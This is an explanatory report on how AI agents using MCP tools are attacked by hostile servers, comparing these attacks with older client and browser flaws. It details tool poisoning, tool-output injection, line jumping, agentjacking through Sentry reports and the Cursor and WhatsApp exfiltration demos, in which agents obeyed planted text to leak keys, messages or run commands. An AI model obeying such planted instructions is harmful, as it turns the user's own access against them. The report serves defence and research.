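# AI agents as clients of hostile servers

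## How an AI agent becomes a client, and whom it has to trust

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading a file or searching a mailbox. The model reads the result of each action and then chooses the next one. The functions it can call are its *tools*, and many of them belong to someone else. To use an outside tool, the agent sends a request to a server and acts on the reply, which makes it a client in the same sense as a web browser or a mail program. The reply usually contains text, and a language model can take any text it reads as an instruction.

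A server may be malicious, or may pass on material from someone who is, and the agent that reads the reply often has access to its user's files and accounts. Interest in this problem has grown with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, most of them built by community developers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a later count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories by February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development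 kits, though automated builds inflate such figures.

### The loop, with one harmless example

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on how agents delegate work, divides the loop into four steps: the model reads its context, proposes an action, the action runs, and the result is added to the context for the next step. *Context* means all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the list of tools and anything returned by earlier calls.

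Suppose a user wants to buy a kettle and asks an agent to summarise what customers think of a certain model. An outside service holds the reviews and offers a tool for searching them. The run goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's software asks the review server which tools it offers. The server returns one entry, with a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and a specification of its parameters (a product name and a maximum number of reviews).
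2. The user types the request. The software sends it to the model together with the tool list.
3. The model cannot fetch anything itself. It writes a short structured message that names the review tool and fills in the parameters.
4. Some applications now ask the user to approve the call. The software then sends it to the server.
5. The server runs the search and returns twenty reviews as text.
6. The software adds the reviews to the context and runs the model again. The model may write the summary, ask for more reviews or turn to a different tool.

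*MCP Tools* (Beretta, Carlock and Pease), a guide from the security company Elastic, describes much the same sequence for a request to summarise security alerts.

For security, the last step matters most. The user thinks of the reviews as material for a summary, but they are now also part of the input the model uses to choose everything it does next. As Dehghantanha (2026) describes it in *SoK*, the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses to go on. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a single turn of conversation with the company's coding agent may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows as the conversation does. A review that arrived with the third call can still be in the prompt at the ninetieth, unless the software has trimmed it. No one fixes the sequence of calls in advance; as *Bounded Agents* points out, it emerges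 from the model's reading of a context that includes untrusted data.

### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The *host* is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It coordinates the model, keeps the conversation history and enforces security policy. For each connection, the host creates a *client*, a component that communicates with exactly one server. The *server* is the program that provides the tools.

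A server can run on the user's own machine, as servers that give access to local files typically do, or on a computer elsewhere. A local server written by a malicious author can do damage without involving the model, like ordinary malware. A remote server receives what the agent sends, but beyond that its influence depends mostly on what it sends back.

Under this design, the full conversation history stays with the host, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server. This protects data from direct snooping, but the host still gathers text from all its connections into one context. Although the review server cannot read the user's mail, its text can appear alongside that mail in the context of a model that can call both servers.

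Most of the traffic that concerns security consists of two messages, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. The client sends `tools/list` to get a server's list of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, each tool has a name, a description and an *input schema*, which lists the parameters and their types. The application then merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry for the model, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the chosen arguments, and the server returns a result. A server may also change its list later and notify the client, which normally fetches the new version. In the documentation's walk-through, the application updates the model's set of tools even during a conversation.

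Text written by the server reaches the model in three places. One is the tool description, which arrives before any call so that the model can judge when the tool is useful. Beretta and colleagues stress that this description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool.

The parameter schema contains prose as well as type information. In the specification's weather example, the location parameter has a note saying that it takes a city name or zip code. Models rely partly on such names and notes to fill in parameters, so whoever writes the schema has some influence over which data the agent sends.

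The tool response comes last, and it may hold text, images, audio or structured data. It may also hold an error message, which the specification advises clients to pass to the model so that the model can correct its call and try again.

### The trust direction problem

Ordinary service security protects servers from clients, because the server holds the assets and the client may be an attacker. A bank's website requires a login, checks that the account belongs to the customer, rejects malformed input and slows down anyone who sends too many requests.

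MCP's tool specification keeps much of this emphasis. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs, whereas most of the client's checks, including validating results before the model sees them, are only recommended. Requiring servers to clean up their outputs makes sense when the server is honest, but it doesn't protect the client when the server is the attacker.

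When the client is an AI agent, much of what an attacker wants is on the client's side. The agent can open the user's mailbox and files, while a review server holds reviews. An attacker who controls the server doesn't need to break into the client, because the client contacts the server and reads whatever it sends back. The client holds the user's authority and must guard against the server it relies on. The literature has no fixed name for this arrangement, so this report calls it the *trust direction problem*. Checking the server's identity does not solve it, because a valid certificate shows which server answered but not whether the answer is safe to act on.

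Surapani and colleagues use two graphs to describe the same difficulty. One records who passed authority to whom, from the user through the agent to the tool. The other records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A tool endpoint appears in the first as something the agent needs permission to use, and in the second as a source of untrusted text. A conventional permission check uses only the authority graph. It can establish that the agent may search the reviews and read the user's mail, but determining whether a review may cause the agent to read that mail requires both graphs.

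Published threat models differ on how much trust a server deserves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the host as most trusted, followed by the client, the server, which it calls "conditionally trusted", and the outside services behind the server. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes all outside providers, including MCP servers, as untrustworthy and treats the agent as "honest but vulnerable".

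In practice, hosts add a server's response to the model's context as trusted input by default, according to *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026). In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged that most clients still trust a server because it has been installed.

The stricter view seems the better basis for design. Conditional trust works only if somebody can check the condition. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is still what the user approved.

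### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can occupy several positions, and the most powerful is to write a server that is malicious from the start. In the scenario that Zhao and colleagues study, the attacker publishes the server on a public platform under an appealing name and waits for people to install it. The attacker controls all the code and public documentation, and never has to violate the protocol. The user, the host application and the model are not malicious.

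A server can also begin honest and turn. An intruder may take it over after users have approved it, or its owner may ship an update with hidden logic. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give this a simple form. Let *r<sub>t</sub>* be the honest result of call number *t*, let *A* be the attacker's alteration, and let *N* be the point at which the server turns. The server then returns

- *r<sub>t</sub>* while *t* < *N*, and
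- *A*(*r<sub>t</sub>*) once *t* ≥ *N*.

If *N* is zero, the server is malicious from the start. With any larger *N*, someone who tests the server before it turns malicious sees only honest behaviour. In this threat model, the attacker controls one server's responses but cannot alter the user's or developer's instructions, intercept traffic to other servers, or observe the model's hidden reasoning. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also assume that the tool schemas stay trustworthy, which favours the defender, since an intruder with full control of a server could rewrite the tool list too.

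In the remaining case, the server is honest. Anyone can post a review on the review service, including one written for AI agents instead of shoppers. The reviewer controls a few sentences in one response and can't choose when an agent fetches them. Dehghantanha distinguishes this "malicious content provider" from attackers who compromise a component or a service, and notes that the provider need not be a user of the agent system. In a case that fits this pattern, the official MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting site, could read issues that outsiders can file in public projects, and it also gave the agent access to private projects.

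| Attacker's position | Tool description and parameter schema | Tool response | Server's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a malicious server | Full control | Full control | Full control |
| Intruder in, or owner of, a server that changes after approval | Control from the change onwards, if it extends to the tool list | Control from the change onwards | Control from the change onwards, to the depth of the compromise |
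| Third party whose text an honest server relays | None | Only the attacker's own passage | None |

The term *hostile server* covers both servers that are malicious from the start and servers that change after approval. Vetting before installation can catch the first kind but not the second. A stored fingerprint of a tool's description would reveal a later rewrite, but the tool can start returning different things while its description stays the same. Neither measure helps when a server works as promised but relays a malicious review.

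### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In *prompt injection*, an attacker controls a model's actions by placing text in material the model reads, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. The attack is called *tool poisoning* when the text is in a tool description or other tool metadata, and *tool-output injection* when it is in a tool response. A hostile server can also do harm without injecting instructions, for example by returning false reviews that the agent then summarises.

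The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a website runs as a database command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person directly tricks a model into producing something its maker would find embarrassing. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, even though it often puts their own users at risk.

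Willison traces the weakness to how models take in text. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the kettle reviews reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably use the source of an instruction to determine whether to follow it.

The analogy with SQL injection is limited because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, points out that a language model has no such inherent separation. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between the two. The guidance suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

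That phrase alludes to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in that directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

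Each line of the compiler's code was correct when written. As Hardy explains, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and it held other sensitive files besides the billing file.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability*, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the file. A user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

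An agent is a deputy of this kind, except that its user is innocent and the trouble comes from a party the agent consulted along the way. At Tymshare, the trouble came from the person giving the orders. As Surapani and colleagues put it, untrusted content from a tool borrows the authority of the human user.

The agent is also easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which took a file name in a place meant for file names. Text almost anywhere in an agent's context can affect what the agent does next. Someone who writes a kettle review cannot open a reader's mailbox, but the reader's agent can. If the model treats a sentence in the review as a request, the mail server receives a valid call from an authorised client.

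The damage depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the data to whoever wrote the content. An agent that can only search kettle reviews puts little at risk, but connecting it to a mailbox it can read and send from adds the other two. Because people routinely combine tools from several servers, the Model Context Protocol maintainers treat the risk as a property of the whole session. One family of defences, taint tracking, accordingly follows untrusted data through the agent's run.

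## How attacks on agents compare with older attacks on browsers and other clients

Hostile servers attacked client software long before AI agents existed. File-copying programs and database clients have let servers overwrite or take their users' files, and browser makers have spent decades dealing with untrusted pages. That history is useful to people who design agents, as long as agents are similar enough to these older clients.

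### Two clients that trusted the reply

The program `scp` copies files between computers over an encrypted connection. *An ancient OpenSSH vulnerability* (Sintonen, 2019) explains that in the program's original design, the server chose which files to send, and the client checked only that their names didn't point outside the destination folder. A hostile server could therefore overwrite any file in that folder, and in its subfolders too if the user had asked for a whole directory tree. Someone who copied one document into their home folder might also receive a settings file that their command shell would run the next time it started. Related flaws let the server alter what the program displayed, so the user saw only the expected document arrive.

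Sintonen traced the flaw to `rcp`, the 1983 program that `scp` is based on, and listed a similar report from 2000. The flaw has a medium severity score of 5.9 in OSV, a public vulnerability database (*CVE-2019-6111*, 2019).

OpenSSH (2019), the project behind the most common version of `scp`, added the missing check in version 8.0. The client now compares the names of the files the server sends with the names the user asked for. This works less well when the user types a wildcard, such as `*.txt` for every text file in a folder, because the server works out which files match and the client can't always reproduce that list. The client may therefore refuse files that match the request, so the developers added an option to turn the check off. They also described the protocol as "not readily fixed", and three years later they stopped using it by default (Miller, 2022, *Announce*).

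MySQL, a widely used database, has a command that loads a file from the client's machine into a table. The client sends the command to the server, which parses it and replies with the name of the file to transfer. MySQL's *Security Considerations for LOAD DATA LOCAL* warns that a modified server could name a different file and obtain any file the client's user can read. It could also request a file in reply to an unrelated command. MySQL's basic advice is not to connect to untrusted servers. The feature is also off by default, and clients can restrict it to one directory.

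In 2008 the developers changed the client library so that it would answer such a request only after the client had issued a file-loading command, according to MySQL's *Bug #29605*. The database company Percona later tested several clients and found that one from MariaDB, an offshoot of MySQL, still sent files. MariaDB promised to add a check like the one from 2008.

The fix for both programs was to check that the reply matched the request. Agent software can have similarly simple flaws, and the same kind of fix works for them. For example, mcp-remote, a program that links AI applications to remote MCP servers, had such a flaw. Checking replies against requests does much less against prompt injection. If an agent asks for twenty kettle reviews, a malicious review still matches the request. Software can require a price tool to return a number, but most of what agents ask for is prose.

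A commenter in the discussion below Sintonen's advisory argued that copying by wildcard is inherently unsafe because the user doesn't say precisely enough what they want, and no validation can make up for that. The same problem arises with agents, which make similarly imprecise requests all the time.

### How browsers keep sites apart

A browser also acts with its user's authority and deals with many servers at once. When someone logs in to a bank, the site gives the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that the browser can attach this cookie even when a page from another site triggered the request. If that page could also read the reply, any site a person visited could read their email.

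Under the *same-origin policy*, a script (code that a page gives the browser to run) can read data only from its own origin. An *origin* is the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how strict this definition is. Two pages on the same host share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page do not, and adding or dropping the "www" also changes the origin. If an attacker's page is open in one tab and a bank's page in another, the browser blocks the attacker's script from reading the bank's page.

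According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, one origin may broadly send information to another but may not receive information from it. *Cross-site request forgery* (CSRF) exploits the permission to send. A malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as an instruction to a bank to transfer money, and the browser includes the customer's cookie. The bank treats this as a valid request from its customer and transfers the money, even though the attacker can't read the reply. The browser is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

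In *cross-site scripting* (XSS), a legitimate site puts a visitor's input into a page, and the browser runs it as code. The script runs with that page's own origin, so the same-origin policy gives no protection, as a web security guide from Rutgers University points out. In *reflected* XSS, the attacker hides the script in a link, and when the victim follows it, the site copies the script into the page it returns. In *persistent* XSS, the site stores the script, perhaps as a comment, and serves it to everyone who opens the page.

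### Old attacks in agentic browsers

An *agentic browser* has an AI agent built in, which can read pages, and often click and type, on the user's behalf. The websites it visits are the servers in this case. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a study the security company published in January 2026, describes attacks on several such browsers. It divides the system into four *trust zones*:

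- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, chiefly those of the company that runs the model
- browsing origins, meaning the sites the user deals with, each a separate zone with its own private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' websites and documents

Each tool moves data between zones, and the researchers name four kinds of movement that can go wrong. *Injection* brings untrusted material into the chat context. *Data into context* brings in private information from a site the user is logged in to. *Context into sites* goes the other way, for example when the agent logs the user in somewhere or changes their browsing history. *Context out* sends something from the chat to the external network. Any tool that can make a web request can do this, because the request can carry information.

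The researchers combined these to reproduce several familiar attacks.

| What happened | Violations involved | Older attack, according to Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated false statements from a web page or PDF | Injection | Reflected XSS |
| The agent sent part of the conversation to the attacker | Injection, context out | Reflected XSS |
| The agent leaked data from a site on which the attacker had posted text | Injection, context out | Persistent XSS |
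| The agent fetched data from a second site, using the user's login, and leaked it | Injection, data into context, context out | CSRF |
| The agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account | Injection, context into sites | None given |

In the persistent case, the attacker only had to send the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent followed the instructions in the attacker's message and passed on contact names or snippets of other messages. Any site that shows one user's text to another is open to the same attack, including Slack, Reddit and Wikipedia.

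The CSRF label only partly fits these attacks. Trail of Bits chose it because the instructions come from one place while the agent uses the user's login at another. But in classic CSRF the attacker can't see the reply, whereas here the agent reads it and passes it to the attacker, which the same-origin policy was meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the mechanism from XSS, because the agent carries the data from one site to the other and no script runs under the victim site's origin.

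*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) uses the term "action forgery" for an attack in which one page gets the agent to submit a form on another site. This attack resembles CSRF more closely. Websites commonly defend their forms with a secret value that pages on other sites cannot read. An agent that opens the form in the user's session receives the value with the rest of the page, so this defence fails.

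Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher and vendor agree on how and when to publish a flaw. Readers therefore can't repeat the tests or check whether the flaws remain. The study shows that the attacks can work on real products, but it gives no success rates.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents and assistants in January and February 2026. Four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet) could read frames from other origins. A frame is a page embedded in another page, as advertisements often are. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read frames, even from the same site, although Edge's assistant did read other tabs. The researchers conclude that where an agent can read content from other origins, the same-origin policy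 is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

The researchers carried out a complete theft only on Atlas, and even that evidence is limited. Their basic test of whether agents obey a page made the attacker's job much easier, because the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection.

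Wang and colleagues measured how often leaks happen with a benchmark called SOPBench. An agent first handles private data on one site, then does a harmless task on a second site where the attacker has placed text. Most of the pages imitate real sites. A run counts as a violation only if the exact data the attacker wanted appears on the second site. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, running GPT-5.4 against handwritten attack text, leaked from a personnel portal to Reddit in 3% of runs, but when the second site was a Google Form, it leaked in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private data. ChatGPT Atlas leaked at least once in 48 of the 50 pairings of sites, though each pairing was run only three times.

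BrowserOS also leaked private data when there was no attacker. The researchers embedded a private page as a frame in another site's page, then asked the agent to summarise everything visible and enter the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent copied the private data into the text box every time. The researchers saw no such leaks when it visited the two sites one after the other, with no malicious text.

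### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin that has contributed to the chat, counting each attached file as a separate origin. While the list is empty, the agent may make requests freely. Once the list has one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. If the list has more than one, the agent may make no requests, because nobody can tell which of them influenced what the model wrote.

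The browser allows the request only if the context contains no origins or contains only the origin the agent wants to contact.

The rule limits where the agent can send things after it reads any text, in case that text has taken control of it. The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on whether the text looks malicious.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read a shop's kettle reviews and put the best-rated model in the basket. The list is empty at first, so the agent can open the shop's site, which adds the shop to the list. The agent can then load more reviews, compare models and fill the basket, all on the same origin. If a malicious review contains an instruction to send the conversation to another site, the browser blocks the request.

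Suppose the user wants to compare prices at two shops. The agent opens the first shop, and the list contains that shop. The second shop is a different origin, so the browser blocks the request and the agent never sees the second price. The user could run two separate chats and compare the prices by hand, but they wanted the agent to do that work.

The rule causes more trouble for web search. Because results mix text from many sources, Trail of Bits recommends treating search as a tool with several origins, which the agent may use only while its list of origins is empty. After one search the list has several origins, so the agent can't open any of the pages it found. Attachments cause a similar problem, because a PDF counts as an origin. An agent that has read an invoice can't go to the supplier's website to pay it. An agent that followed this rule would be close to useless for shopping around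 or for research. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs further study.

The rule also doesn't stop attacks within a single site, because an origin identifies only the site, which may carry text from millions of people who have no reason to trust each other. In the Instagram attack, the private messages and the attacker's message had the same origin. Trail of Bits notes that the agent could leak the data through Instagram's own chat if it had a tool for using the page. The rule would allow this because the request goes to the one permitted origin. The GitHub case described earlier is similar, because one server gave the agent access to both outsiders' text and private projects.

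Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the memory of several products carries information from one tab or chat to another. After visiting their test pages, Comet could list animals that a fictional user had mentioned on different sites. A list of origins that was reset for each chat would miss material that came back through the agent's memory.

### Looser versions of the rule

Google has adopted a less strict design for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, notes that agents must work across sites, for example collecting ingredients from a recipe on one site and filling a shopping basket on another. The design gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may only read from the *read-only* set, but may read, click and type on the *read-writable* set. The model cannot see frames from any other origin. A separate gating function, which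 does not see web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. Another check allows web addresses written by the model only if they are already known to be public, since a made-up address could be used to leak data.

This design allows the two-shop comparison. Both shops are relevant, so the agent can read both and fill a basket at the cheaper one, but it can't access the user's mailbox. A malicious review at one shop might still affect what the agent buys at the other. The protection also depends on how the gate decides which sites are relevant, and for new sites it uses a model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how well this would resist malicious input. According to Parker, Google's simpler first version tracked only the read-writable set.

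Wang and colleagues keep the strict definition of an origin but let data move between origins if the user approves. Their system, SOPGuard, labels each piece of text with the origin it came from. Anything the agent writes, such as a summary, inherits the labels of the text it draws on. Before the agent types text into a page, the browser compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, the browser pauses and asks the user for approval.

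The hard part is working out which sources went into a new text. SOPGuard prompts the agent's model to identify the earlier items it used. Labeling the text with every source the agent had seen would be more cautious, but a comment based only on the current page would then carry the label of every earlier page, and the user would get constant false alarms. The researchers compared the model's answers with human annotators' labels, on a scale where 1 means the two sets of origins are identical. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 in tests with two to ten origins.

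In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on the benchmark to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically detectable drop in the number completed.

That zero shows that the browser asked for approval at the right moments, since a transfer the user approves does not count as a violation. It does not measure how well people would answer, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users often failed to notice warnings and grew tired of permission prompts. The labels also come from a model that has read the attacker's text, so the check is partly exposed to the weakness it guards against. In addition, SOPGuard checks what the agent types into pages, while Trail of Bits got data out through the web addresses the agent opened.

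### Where the analogy breaks down

Web developers prevent XSS largely by *escaping*. HTML, the language of web pages, marks its commands with particular characters, such as angle brackets. A site can convert those characters in a visitor's comment into a harmless form, so that the browser displays the comment as text instead of running it. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way, by keeping the command separate from the values so that no value can act as an instruction. Both defences depend on a grammar that distinguishes code from data.

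Language models have no such grammar. David C, who wrote the UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on prompt injection, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The sentence is ordinary English, with no special character to convert. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

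Trail of Bits compares prompt injection to reflected XSS because both blur the boundary between data and instructions. A developer can fix an XSS bug by adding the missing escape that caused it, but there is no equivalent escape to add for prompt injection.

Filtering is the nearest substitute, but it works poorly. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Wang and colleagues tested five more sophisticated detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. One, WebSentinel, caught almost every malicious page but also flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Another, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the malicious pages.

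History gives some reason to doubt that the gap is permanent. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a blog post by a browser security specialist at Microsoft, notes that ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory, and that web pages mix text with scripts. Both designs led to long series of attacks. Engineers later added some separation to each, through processors that mark off data from code and site policies that limit which scripts can run. The blogger does not know whether a language model could have a comparable division. Separation was easier to add to the older systems because a processor already treats running an instruction and reading a value as different operations. A language model's trained preference for instructions is only a tendency, so it is not guaranteed to hold.

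Site reputation lists, another common browser defence, also protect agents poorly. The Microsoft specialist works on a service that blocks known phishing and malware sites, and considers it "wildly insufficient" against prompt injection. New malicious sites appear constantly, and the service would probably not recognise one that attacks only agents. A list of approved sites fails too, because reputable sites are full of comments, advertisements and reviews by strangers.

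The older defenses that carry over to agents are those that work even if the model is fooled. David C recommends limiting the system's actions in ways that do not depend on a language model. David C also cites a principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level when it processes information from that party. An agent that has read a stranger's kettle review would then have no more access to the user's mailbox than the stranger does. Origin rules apply the same idea to websites, but they are difficult to apply to agents because an agent's context, unlike a browser script, rarely belongs to a single origin.

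Isolation also applies to agents. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data, a simple form of capability confinement. This keeps private site data out of the context and stops the agent from acting as the user. The agent can still repeat a false statement from a malicious page or leak what the user has typed into the chat. It also can't do anything that needs an account, such as booking a table and emailing a calendar reminder, the sort of errand the Microsoft specialist cites as a selling point of agents. For these tasks, Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in again inside the separate browser. This adds a step for the user and exposes that one account to any malicious content the agent reads next.

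## Demonstrated attacks, disclosed flaws and incidents

Researchers have attacked agents through hostile servers many times since early 2025, and criminals have begun to as well. Some attacks exploited ordinary bugs in client software, which patches can fix. Others worked because a model followed instructions in text it should have treated as data, because software kept relying on a user's approval after the approved item had changed, or because an attacker's server replaced the one that runs the model.

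### A bug in the client's own code

At first, many AI applications could connect only to MCP servers on the user's own machine. The program mcp-remote gets around this limit by running locally and passing messages between the application and a remote server. In July 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw that let the remote server run commands on the user's computer. The flaw is number CVE-2025-6514 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how an attack would go:

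1. The user adds the server's address to the application's settings and restarts the application.
2. mcp-remote contacts the server, which replies that the client must log in.
3. mcp-remote asks the server for the address of its login page.
4. The server returns a specially written address, and mcp-remote tries to open it in the user's browser.

The client checked that the reply had the form of an address, but an address can point to a program instead of a web page. On Windows, the software that opened the address used a command shell, which ran part of the text as a command, so JFrog could run any command it liked. On macOS and Linux, where the software did not use a shell, JFrog could start programs but had little control over what they did.

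The attack was complete before the application had fetched the server's list of tools, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped it. The flaw has more in common with those in `scp` and the MySQL client than with prompt injection, and like them it could be fixed in ordinary code.

Unless the connection was encrypted, an attacker on the same local network could also intercept the user's request and answer in the server's place. JFrog considered this likely inside organisations, where people tend to trust servers on their own network.

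The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the program's maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it in 0.1.16. JFrog called it the first case in which connecting to an untrusted remote MCP server gave full control of the client's operating system in a realistic setting. The setting was realistic in that the software was real and popular (Cloudflare and Hugging Face both published guides that used it). JFrog demonstrated the flaw but did not report an attack on users.

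### Instructions in tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published the demonstrations that made tool poisoning widely known. In one, a server offered a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but its description contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer, including login keys, and send their contents in an extra parameter. The agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a simplified version that hid the stolen data.

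In another demonstration, the agent was connected to an honest server that gave it access to the user's WhatsApp messages and a hostile server that seemed to offer a trivial service. The hostile server presented a harmless description when the user approved it, then replaced it with one that contained instructions to send the user's message history to the attacker's phone number. The agent was to do this with the honest server's own tool for sending messages, so the hostile server never handled them. Invariant Labs also showed a version with no hostile server, in which the attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions and the agent read them when it listed the user's chats.

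MCP's design keeps servers apart, and in the WhatsApp case that separation held only in the narrow sense that the servers communicated through the model rather than directly. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* makes this point about tool poisoning in general. It adds that a tool's description enters the model's context as soon as the client connects, before the application asks the user to approve a call. Applications ask for consent at that later stage on the assumption that a tool can do harm only when called. Trail of Bits calls the attack "line jumping" because the attacker's text reaches the model ahead of the consent check.

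Trail of Bits's demonstration used a tool description with the false claim that every command on the user's operating system needed a certain prefix. The prefix was itself a command that let anyone with access to the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. Claude Desktop and the other applications the company tested added the prefix when they ran commands through other tools, even if they never called the tool with the malicious description.

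A careful user could still have spotted the prefix and refused, since approval windows show the command. Trail of Bits is sceptical of this safeguard. Several code editors let users turn off command approval, and people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well, which makes it harder for them to notice that one part of a plausible command doesn't belong.

Trail of Bits also describes more serious hypothetical scenarios, such as a description that makes the model write subtly insecure code or leave out security warnings. It offers no fix, but recommends reviewing descriptions before connecting, disconnecting unused servers, and raising an alert whenever a description changes. Such an alert would have exposed the change in the WhatsApp demonstration but would not have helped with the calculator, whose description was malicious from the start.

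### Instructions in the data

Attackers don't need a hostile server if a legitimate one will carry their text. In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, showed this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. Websites send these reports from their visitors' browsers, so the key for sending them is in the page's publicly readable code. The key allows sending reports but not reading them, and Sentry describes it in its documentation as safe to publish.

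*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that Tenet demonstrated. The attacker copies a company's Sentry key from its website and uses it to send Sentry a false error report, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer at the company later asks a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server and runs the code recommended in the false one, with all the developer's permissions.

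Every component here works as designed. The website has to publish the key, Sentry has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, and the developer has a good reason to ask for help with errors. Letting anyone submit reports with a public key was sensible when a false report could at worst waste a programmer's time.

Muncaster reports that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets, with an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The attack sometimes worked even when the agent had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use to send them a false report, but a report could harm an organisation only if its developers had connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands. All these figures come from Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks.

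Agents that do security work are particularly exposed because their work involves contacting hostile systems. Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is an open framework for agents that look for weaknesses in other systems. Oracle's Per Mannermaa Rynning discovered that a system under examination could take over the agent, and reported this to the project. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) then studied the problem systematically in the paper *Cybersecurity AI*.

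In the researchers' main example, their server first sent an ordinary reply, then a page with a note that supposedly documented a vulnerability and included an encoded command. The agent treated the command as a discovery, decoded it and prepared to run it. Running it would have given the attacker control of the tester's machine, so the researchers intercepted the command. In another test, the agent sent the server a list of its own settings, including a secret access key.

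CAI already wrapped replies from outside in markers that labelled them as data, but the markers didn't prevent the attack. The researchers think the markers may have made the text look more trustworthy, but they didn't measure this effect.

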